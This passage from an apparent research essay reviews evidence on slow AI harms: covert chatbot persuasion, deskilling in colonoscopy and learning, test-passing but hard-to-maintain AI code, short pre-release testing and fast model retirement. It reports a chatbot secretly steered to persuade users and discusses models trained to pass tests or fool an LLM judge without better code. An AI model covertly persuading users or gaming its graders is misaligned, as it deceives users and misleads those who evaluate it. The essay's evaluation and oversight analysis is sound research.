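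The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterward. In a side experiment, they told participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. About 60% of the chatbot's effect remained after three weeks. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.22 by then, still more than six times the covert effect.

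A company that tried this might also lose customers. Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which they expected people's views to be easy to change, and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Both choices probably made covert persuasion more effective than usual. But they also told the chatbot to be restrained, and they changed only its instructions, whereas a company could train a model to persuade or slant its answers on many subjects at once. A shift of one percentage point could also decide a close election, though the data are compatible with no effect.

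Still, this is good evidence that a feared cumulative harm can be small. The short experiments exaggerated the danger because they measured how persuasive a conversation is but not how often people have one.

### Why skill loss stays hidden

An AI tool can hide its users' loss of skill. Suppose a doctor finds growths in 28 of every 100 patients when working alone and in 35 with AI. If those rates later fall to 22 alone and 33 with AI, the clinic will still find growths in more patients than it did before it bought the tool, and the doctor's decline will be visible only when they work without it.

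A 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues looked for such a loss in colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Four centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or a cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience.

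The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the fall. The two groups of patients differed in sex and in how many received sedation. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but others may have remained. Zhou also points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so if doctors missed more growths, these may have been mostly the less dangerous ones.

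*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skills. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) now provides evidence against skill loss. The trial followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

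| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The result does not exclude a moderate loss, since the 95% range for the experienced doctors runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase.

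Both studies may be right. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never came to rely on it. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, and they may have been less attentive on the days without it. That inattention would harm patients, but it might pass soon after a clinic stopped using AI. Only a study that measured reliance as well as results could test these explanations.

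If doctors' unaided performance does fall, the decline would also distort comparisons between doctors with and without AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of this difference could arise because doctors who had grown used to AI did worse without it. Checking this would require knowing how much each doctor had used AI before.

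People still learning a skill risk never acquiring it. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without one, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely prevented the drop in exam scores.

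*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found something similar with 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster at the practice tasks, and they scored 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for the others. These experiments detected the problem without following anyone for months because they tested people without the tool. They cannot show whether the students or programmers would have caught up later.

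### What a few weeks can rule out

A trial of a few weeks can rule out a large average effect within that time. The trial of warm chatbots, for example, makes it unlikely that a month with a warm chatbot instead of a cold one changes the average person's emotional health by more than 0.05 standard deviations. But if an effect of that size recurred every month, it would add up to a large change of 0.6 standard deviations in a year. Nothing in the trial suggests that this happens, but four weeks of data cannot rule it out.

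The trend within a trial helps predict what might happen after it ends. The effect of covert persuasion did not grow over eight weeks, so there is little reason to expect a large one after a year of the same treatment. Attachment to warm chatbots was still rising after four weeks, so the final measurement may understate how attached people become with longer use. Neither trend is certain to continue, especially if developers change their models.

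Even a longer trial would have to be enormous to detect rare harms. If 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated, a trial of 2,000 people would include one or two such users. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a chatbot doubled the rate, researchers would need about 34,000 people in each group. No university study of chatbots has been close to that large, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could run one with a small fraction of its users.

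## Code that passes its tests and must be maintained later

Developers often judge AI-written code by running tests for a few minutes, a much shorter window than a trial with users. Passing the tests shows that the code works now, but not how hard it will be to change later. Developers on open-source projects that adopted the Cursor coding tool worked faster for about two months, but the code stayed more complex for longer. Maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, would have rejected about half of the test-passing changes that AI models wrote in 2024 and 2025. But in a 2026 experiment, AI-written code was no harder for AI agents to build on than human-written code, as long as it still passed its earlier tests.

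### How tests grade code

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, a model gets a description and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). According to the research group Epoch AI, two sets of tests then decide the score. One checks that the patch fixes the problem, and the other checks that whatever worked before still works. Nobody reads the patch, so readability and duplicated code don't affect the score.

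Developers also use tests as a reward in training, because tests take few resources to run and, unlike with human raters, flattery cannot affect their results. If a patch earns 1 for passing and 0 for failing, tidy and untidy patches that pass earn the same. Suppose 20% of a model's patches are tidy and pass, 30% are untidy and pass, and the other half fail. Training the model until nearly all its patches pass would raise the first two shares to about 40% and 60%. Passing untidy patches would become more common, but only in proportion to passing tidy ones. The reward favours untidiness only if untidy attempts pass more often than tidy ones.

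Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers write the tests in a patch to check one specific change, so the tests may fail a different, equally valid solution.

### Two patches that pass the same tests

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a task in which a model had to add a helper called LOG_WARNING to a C++ program and use it for every warning. The helper prints to "standard error", the usual channel for error messages. For a warning two lines long, one patch might contain this:

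```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This format is old.\n"
              << "Please convert your files.\n";
```

Another might contain this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This format is old.\n";
std::cerr << "Please convert your files.\n";
```

Both patches print the same text in the same place, so both pass any test of the program's output. If the project later decides to send warnings to a file, a programmer working with the first patch only has to edit the helper. With the second patch, that edit redirects only the first line of each warning, and the second line still appears on the screen until the programmer changes it separately. If the program has 30 such warnings, the change takes 31 edits instead of one, and a programmer who misses some will leave users with half a message. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second kind of patch.

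### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for such problems in real projects. The researchers found 806 GitHub projects with a settings file for Cursor and took the file's first appearance as the date of adoption, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They matched these projects with 1,380 similar ones that had no such file and compared how the two groups changed from month to month.

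| Measure | Average change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code added per month | +29% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) per month | +3%, not significant |
| Warnings from an automated code checker | +30% |
| Code complexity | +42% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7%, not significant |

In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as expected, but this gain in speed had disappeared after two months. Warnings and complexity stayed high.

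Much of the added complexity seems to come from having more code, because the measure is a total for the whole project. In a second statistical model that accounted for project size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by only 9%. He et al. suggest that the code Cursor writes may be more complicated because AI developers train models to pass tests rather than to write readable code.

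The estimates don't support messier code as the main explanation for the projects' later slowdown. By the second model's estimates, a 42% rise in complexity would reduce the lines added in the following month by about a fifth. Complexity would have had to rise more than threefold to cancel the early gain. He et al. think many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. Consistent with this, output stayed higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings.

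The typical project in the study was small, with about three contributors, and the tools of that time are now outdated. Lines added is also a crude measure of speed, since a good programmer sometimes makes progress by deleting code.

A project's maintainers have to deal with the added complexity themselves, so they have a strong reason to care about it. But it is hard to trace a slow month back to a tool adopted a year earlier. For the project, this is a case of late detection. For the company selling the tool, it may be closer to misplaced payoff, because customers buy the tool before they face the extra maintenance.

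### What maintainers would accept

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches as they would any contribution. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they approved only 68% of the human-written ones.

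METR counted that 68% as a full score, so a model whose patches were approved 34% of the time would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower in the maintainers' reviews than on the tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points.

Maintainers rejected some patches for reasons unrelated to later maintenance, such as failing to solve the problem or breaking other code. Better tests could have caught these faults at the time. Other patches worked but were too verbose or ignored the project's standards. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, so the gap does not mean that half of the models' work was useless.

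### Making models extend their own code

A more direct way to look for later problems is to make a model extend its own earlier code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) does this with 36 programming problems, which have 196 stages in total. In one, an agent builds a tool that searches Python files, then extends it to other languages and more complicated kinds of search. If the first version has Python-specific rules throughout, the agent has to rewrite much of it. At each stage the agent sees its own earlier code and the new requirements, but never the tests.

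Orlanski and colleagues measured "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in overcomplicated functions. They gave each function a weight:

weight = number of paths through the function × √(lines of code).

A function's weight is its number of paths multiplied by the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of a program's total weight in functions with more than ten paths. For example, a 100-line function with 20 paths has a weight of 200, and ten 25-line functions with four paths each have a combined weight of 200. A program made up of these eleven functions would have an erosion of 50%. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns.

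Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in about 76%, while the average cost of a stage more than doubled from the first to the last. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 human-written projects. This comparison may not be fair, because the agents were writing small new programs and the human projects were established, though hobby projects and major frameworks had similar scores.

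Telling agents to avoid sloppy patterns made their code much cleaner from the start, but in most cases the code still got worse with each stage. The instruction also reduced the share of stages that passed every test by an average of 2.4 percentage points across three models. If cleaner code passes less often, training on tests would slightly favour sloppy code. But one of the three models showed no drop, and the other two may have passed less often because the longer instructions distracted them.

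Newer models have improved more on verbosity than on erosion. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting has a verbosity of 0.16, slightly below the human average, but its erosion is still 0.56. It passes every test at only 16% of stages, which is the best result so far.

None of this shows that eroded code makes the next change harder, because later stages may be harder anyway. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* by giving agents the same task twice. They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. For the second and third changes, an agent started once from the human developers' earlier work and once from its own. The experiment covered five coding systems, each with two models. The table shows how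 often an agent completed the new task with all earlier tests also passing.

| State of the agent's own earlier code | Number of tasks | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

In the last row, agents did at least as well with their own code as with the developers' code. The 95% range for the difference runs from about one point worse with their own code to more than five points better. So the later problems came almost entirely from earlier faults that nobody had fixed, rather than from working code that was hard to build on.

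The middle row partly reflects how Pan and colleagues defined success, which required an agent to repair old faults it had not been told about. On the new task alone, agents starting from faulty code did 7.6 points worse. The agents also could not see the earlier tests. In a real project those tests would normally be in the code, and an agent could run them before finishing, so failures due to unrepaired old faults should be fairly easy to avoid.

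Some code passed its tests but caused failures later. In one sequence, an agent had to make a library work with a newer version of Python. The developers had added a definition that covered the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines it needed to. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next. Later code from the project's history relied on the developers' definition, and eight of ten tests then failed on the agent's version. This comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because the people who wrote the later code knew the definition was there.

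Pan and colleagues followed only two further changes, and half of the developers' patches changed 17 lines or fewer. Poor structure may cause difficulties only after more or larger changes. AI agents also did all the follow-up work, so code that a person would struggle to read could still have counted as a good starting point.

### Benchmarks that grade quality

Companies have begun to grade code on more than whether it passes tests. The AI coding company Cognition released the first version of FrontierCode in June 2026. More than 20 maintainers wrote its tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and listed what they would look for in a solution. A patch scores zero if it fails any requirement they set for merging it (adding it to the project), such as correct behaviour or leaving unrelated files alone. The LOG_WARNING patch that used two channels failed one of these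 requirements. A patch that meets them all earns points for qualities such as readability. Ordinary tests check behaviour, and a language model grades much of the rest against the maintainers' criteria.

In that version, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version that still combines hidden tests with criteria written by maintainers.

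Grading code for quality can change which model looks best. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports two scores for each model, one for working solutions and one for solutions that also meet standards of design and taste.

| Model | Working solutions | Working and tasteful solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
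| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 falls from first place to last. Yet it wrote the code with the least erosion and verbosity among the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested. The two benchmarks set different kinds of tasks, but a company that wanted the most maintainable code would rank GPT-5.5 last using one and first using the other. At least one of these measures must be a poor guide to later maintenance costs, and possibly both are.

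### Is a maintainer's judgement a good surrogate?

Maintainers' judgement deserves trust because they know the project and its likely future, and will probably have to do the later work themselves. They also catch existing faults that tests miss.

But a maintainer's decision to accept or reject a patch is still a prediction about how hard the code will be to maintain. It is also a noisy one, since the maintainers in METR's study turned down almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had already accepted. None of these studies followed accepted and rejected patches to see which were harder to maintain. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) similarly says that acceptance on a benchmark cannot replace evidence about maintainability or developers' effort. Cardiologists also had a plausible reason to suppress extra heartbeats with drugs, but a trial that counted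 deaths found more among the patients who received them.

FrontierCode uses written criteria and a language model as a proxy for the maintainer. If developers trained models against such a judge, the models might learn to score well without making the code any easier to change later. Cognition's task writers look for loopholes by trying to score well with deliberately bad solutions, which should help. The company also doesn't rely on the scores alone. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cognition's Silas Alberti says "we trust no eval" and describes how its engineers use each new model for a day's work and ask whether they would keep the code. That is probably a better test than a benchmark, but a day is still a short window.

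Pan and colleagues' design could largely settle whether maintainers' approval predicts how much work a patch causes later. Researchers could take pairs of patches that pass the same tests, one accepted by maintainers and one rejected, and have programmers or agents do the same later tasks on each. If the tasks took less work on the accepted patches, that would support using approval as a surrogate for maintainability. Until then, I would use approval alongside tests, mainly because it catches faults already present in the code.

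### If rewriting becomes cheap

The best objection to worrying about maintenance costs is that AI is making later changes cheaper. Suppose tidier code costs $100 more now and saves $50 a year for five years. The total saving is $250, so the tidier code is worth writing. But if AI halves the cost of making changes every year, starting with the first, the savings fall to $25, then $12.50 and so on, for a total of about $48. A company would then do better to accept the untidy code and pay for an AI to work on it later.

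The same progress also makes tidy code cheaper to write, so the conclusion depends on which cost falls faster. In Orlanski and colleagues' experiment, asking for better code raised the cost of each stage by only about 12%.

A recent rewrite makes the objection hard to dismiss. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, was tired of worrying about crashes, so in 2026 he had Claude translate its roughly 535,000 lines from Zig to Rust, a language that can rule out many memory errors. Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Anthropic owns Bun and that he used a pre-release model for much of the work. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents produced the new code in about two days and then took about 12 hours to fix some 1,600 compiler errors. The whole job took less than two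 weeks. Willison (2026), a software developer, puts the cost at about $165,000 at public prices, or roughly 31 cents per original line. Anthropic's coding tool has used the new version since June, and "barely anyone noticed" the change.

AI can also keep a large codebase growing, at least for a while. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a project in which agents directed by three engineers wrote about a million lines of code in five months. The rate of accepted changes rose over that time, while a serious maintenance problem would likely have lowered it.

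But Bun was an unusually good candidate for a rewrite, because the new version only had to do what the old one did. Willison notes that Bun's tests could check the new version too, because they were in TypeScript rather than Zig. Each commit also went through two AI reviews, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. In a project with few tests, an agent doing a rewrite could silently drop behaviour that users depend on. Cheap rewriting therefore reduces the value of tidy code much more than the value of good tests.

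A successful translation also doesn't show that the result is easy to change. *Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the new Bun passed 99.8% of its existing tests but contained 13,365 "unsafe" blocks, where Rust's compiler does not fully check memory safety. Some are unavoidable where Rust calls code in other languages, but the rest leave part of the original problem to be fixed later.

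Bun and OpenAI's project are also successes that their companies chose to publish, and skilled engineers led both. If working with AI leaves programmers less able to understand code themselves, fewer people will be able to take over when a rewrite goes wrong. A rewrite also cannot undo past harm, such as a leak of customers' data through a flaw in the old code.

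## Fast release schedules and monitoring after release

AI developers now replace their models often. GPT-5.5, for example, stayed in ChatGPT for less than six months. Outside testers have typically had between a few days and three weeks with a new model. Fast releases let developers correct visible faults within days, but a harm that takes a year to develop will often appear only after the model that caused it has been withdrawn. The incident-reporting rules in Europe and California mostly cover sudden events.

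### How long testers get

*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarizes an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to assess its newest models. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 had undergone six months of testing, while testers of the forthcoming o3 had days. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had run its most demanding misuse tests, which involve training a model further on specialized data to see how dangerous it could become, only on older, less capable models. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

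Published records are patchier than either account. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing periods that developers and testers had disclosed. miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked some of the entries by hand. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Various experts | About 2.5 months before launch (inferred) |
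| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR had two or three weeks with o3, so not every tester was limited to "days". The six-month figure for GPT-4 may also overstate how long earlier testers had. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before the launch but did not disclose how long they had access. We can't establish a steady decline in testing time from the table because the testers did different jobs and many models have no published figure.

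Testers sometimes run out of time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks. Among the recent models in the table, only GPT-5 comes close to that.

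A few more weeks of the same testing would probably reveal additional dangerous capabilities. It would do little to detect harms that develop slowly in users, because testers mostly probe the model and do not follow the people who use it.

### How long models stay in use

Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, as Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) notes. Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, gives the dates: Argon on 30 September, Carbon on 10 November, Hydrogen two days later and Neon on 18 November. The models differ in speed and price, but Neon scored just one point higher than Carbon on Artificial Analysis's main index, so these were hardly four generations. Still, Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app. The trial of covert political persuasion lasted eight weeks, so researchers who started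 a similar trial with Argon in the app on its release day could not have finished it on the same model.

Other developers release models almost as quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 ten weeks after Opus 4.5. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026. That was about seven months after GPT-5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 in between.

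AI companies retire old models almost as quickly as they release new ones. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and set 14 October as its last day in ChatGPT, according to Дорошенко's *OpenAI відправляє GPT-5.5 «на пенсію» через пів року після релізу*. Developers who build on a model can usually keep using it for longer. OpenAI scheduled the original GPT-4o and 16 other model versions for shutdown on 23 October 2026, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). GPT-5 was to follow by 11 December, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026).

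How much this matters for tracing harm depends on how slow the harm is. Suppose people start using a model at a steady rate throughout its time in service, T, and a harm shows after a delay L. The share of affected users whose harm shows while the model is still available is then

1 − L/T,

or zero if L is longer than T.

| Model and where people used it | Time in service | Share, harm after 3 months | Share, harm after 12 months |
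|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original version, developers | 29 months | 90% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 21 months | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-5, developers | 16 months | 81% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5, ChatGPT | Under 6 months | 47% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini app | 7 weeks | 0% | 0% |

So a harm that takes a year to appear will often show up only after the model has been retired, and with the newest models the same may be true of a harm that takes three months. Someone also has to notice the harm and connect it to the model. With rofecoxib, that would have taken two or three years of medical records, long enough for both ChatGPT models in the table to be retired.

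Tracing is probably harder than the table suggests, because a model can change while keeping the same name. For example, someone who used GPT-4o until February 2026 talked to several different versions.

A developer may still be able to trace a harm to a retired model if it has kept the model and records of its use. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models, with few exceptions, for as long as the company exists. Outside researchers usually lose access when a model is retired, so they need the developer's help to repeat a test. Some harms also persist across models. If every version flatters users, researchers can trace the effect to the developer's methods without knowing which version caused it.

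Replacing models quickly also means that a bad version reaches fewer people, but it can upset users. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans of GPT-5.6 objected to its retirement and considered GPT-6.2 inferior. Some may have preferred the old model's answers, while others may have become attached to it, as people did to the warm chatbots in the four-week trial.

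### How often customers switch

The rate at which customers switch AI providers is the closest match to an insurer's churn. Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed about 150 technical leaders for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* and found that 11% had switched providers in the past year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, and 23% had changed nothing. Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, and the mid-2025 survey is old for such a fast-moving market.

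If 11% of business customers leave each year, an AI developer retains 89%. That is far above the marketplace insurer's 53% and close to the 91% at which the payer in the $100 prevention example broke even. After five years, the developer would still have 56% of its original business customers. Churn alone would therefore give it only a weak reason to neglect these customers' later costs.

The comparison is rough, because a company can buy from several AI providers at once and move work between them without formally leaving any. Model retirements also force customers to reconsider their provider. When OpenAI shuts off a model, it also shuts off the versions that customers have adapted to their own data, so they have to redo some of that work whether or not they switch providers.

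Individuals can leave more easily, since many pay nothing and can open a second chatbot in another tab. Growth figures are a poor guide to how many leave. ChatGPT grew from about 500 million weekly users to 910 million, but it could have kept everyone and added 410 million people, or lost 200 million and added 610 million.

Chatbot users can switch easily, and they notice the tone of every reply. A developer that worries about losing them next week therefore also has a reason to please them now, even if it expects most of them to stay for years. Insurers face less of this pressure because their members rarely choose a plan for its preventive care.

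### Does quarterly reporting shorten horizons?

People often blame short-term thinking on the stock market, especially on quarterly profit reporting. If they are right, AI developers might become less willing to spend money on safety after going public.

A survey of managers gives some support to the idea. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed about 400 financial executives. Eighty percent said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and more than half said they would delay a new project even if this sacrificed some value. These answers concern pressure to meet targets, which quarterly reporting may increase but did not create.

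US companies moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports at different times between 1950 and 1970. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, found that companies that began reporting more often reduced their investment substantially compared with companies whose reporting had not changed.

A more recent change in Britain had no such effect. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2017), in *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting*, found that investment did not change materially when quarterly reporting became compulsory in 2007. When the requirement ended in 2014, fewer than 10% of companies stopped reporting quarterly, and they invested no differently from the rest. The British reports could be brief descriptions without full accounts, so they may have put less pressure on managers than American ones. Companies used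 to quarterly reports may also have kept them because investors expected them.

Reporting frequency therefore seems to have an effect in some settings and not in others. I doubt it is the main problem for AI. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when it reportedly cut testing to days, and people attributed the cut to competition. Google's parent company reports every quarter and still invests heavily in data centres that will take years to pay off. Shareholders can evidently wait for a return they expect the company to collect, but they have much less reason to wait for a benefit that goes to users or the public.

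A stock market listing could make it even harder for a company to justify spending with no visible return, such as a year-long study of users. It could also help a little, because listed companies have to disclose significant legal and business risks to investors. This requirement covers slow harms only if they are likely to cost the company money.

### The case for releasing early

Public use reveals rare faults that testers would miss. Suppose a fault occurs in one conversation in 100,000. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing it even once. If a million people each have one conversation on the first day after release, it will occur about ten times. The developer can then correct the model, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it.

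A million users can reveal a one-in-100,000 fault in a day, but finding out how a model affects someone after six months still takes six months, however many users it has. Early release lets observation of slow harms begin sooner, and it exposes all of those users to any such harm in the meantime.

Another argument for early release is that a developer can keep using a model to build its successor while the public waits, as AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* points out. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later. The essay argues that a large gap between the models companies use and those the public can use leaves society less able to understand and react to AI, and concentrates power in the companies. It tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless developers also slow down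 development and internal use. The essay focuses mainly on AI takeover and offers little guidance on slower and milder harms, but access to current models would help researchers study those too.

Both sides can cite OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods, the company saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from what it had learned, and later restored limited access. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so developers need to combine testing with close monitoring and the ability to pause.

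That is a good argument for using a model before declaring it safe, but a weaker one for a fast public schedule, because only a small, monitored group had access to the model. The evaluation window in this account was also too short, since tests meant for shorter tasks missed behaviour that appeared over longer ones. In principle, the developer could have tested longer runs first. Releasing in stages, with each stage long enough for the harms that worry the developer to appear, would keep most of the benefit of real use.

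### Outside testing during training

One remedy is to let outsiders test models earlier. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a developer's own use of a model can pose unacceptable risks, and that thieves could steal a powerful model before its release. Testing just before launch would come too late for either risk.

In September 2026 OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was in talks with METR and Redwood Research but had not named a partner or set terms of access. Anthropic had already chosen the consulting firm Accenture, a major Anthropic customer, and agreed to pay it at least $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with that much at stake may hesitate to publish bad news, and Anthropic wrote that funding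 should come from pooled or government sources.

Earlier access would relieve the time pressure that kept Apollo from assessing Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly addresses sudden dangers, such as a model helping with weapons or acting against instructions. A model in training has no public users, so nobody can observe how it changes them. Testers could still check for behaviour, such as flattery or claims to have feelings, that other studies have linked to harms that develop slowly.

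Evaluators who stay after the release could look for slow harms that the company had no reason to look for, if they had access to records of how people use the models over many months. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for evaluators with access like that of employees, and says they have begun work at Anthropic, which Amodei runs. Their stated task is to judge safety practices and risk controls, which may or may not include looking for slow harms.

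### Waiting periods

Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. The aim is to limit how fast AI helps build better AI. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a broader rule, under which a company could use a new model only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after registering it with an auditor. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90, partly because some problems in more capable models are hard to bring out quickly.

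Waiting periods would slow the overall pace only modestly. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model from the same group, the AI Futures Project, and estimates that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day one. The delays are short because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) considers the 14-day commitment hopelessly inadequate. All these forecasts depend on assumptions about how AI research speeds up that nobody has been able to test.

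Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has also delayed a training run. Lifland puts the delay at six weeks and estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues.

None of these waits is meant to protect users from slow harms. Anthropic's commitment restricts research on future models, and its wording does not prevent the company from releasing a model to the public during the 14 days.

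A waiting period before public release could do more if the developer used it to study people. In 60 to 90 days, researchers could repeat any of the three- to eight-week trials of chatbot users with the new model, though they would have to recruit participants in advance and expose them to some risk. Even 90 days would be too short to detect a harm that takes a year to develop, and a trial of a few thousand people would miss rare crises. Waiting would also delay any improvements in the new model, including safety improvements, so I would reserve it for large changes in how a model treats users.

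### Monitoring people, not only systems

Long-term effects can be measured directly only after release, or in a trial that lasts as long as the harm takes to appear. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes why so little of this measurement happens. The report, written for NIST, the US standards agency, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It lists problems but does not set requirements.

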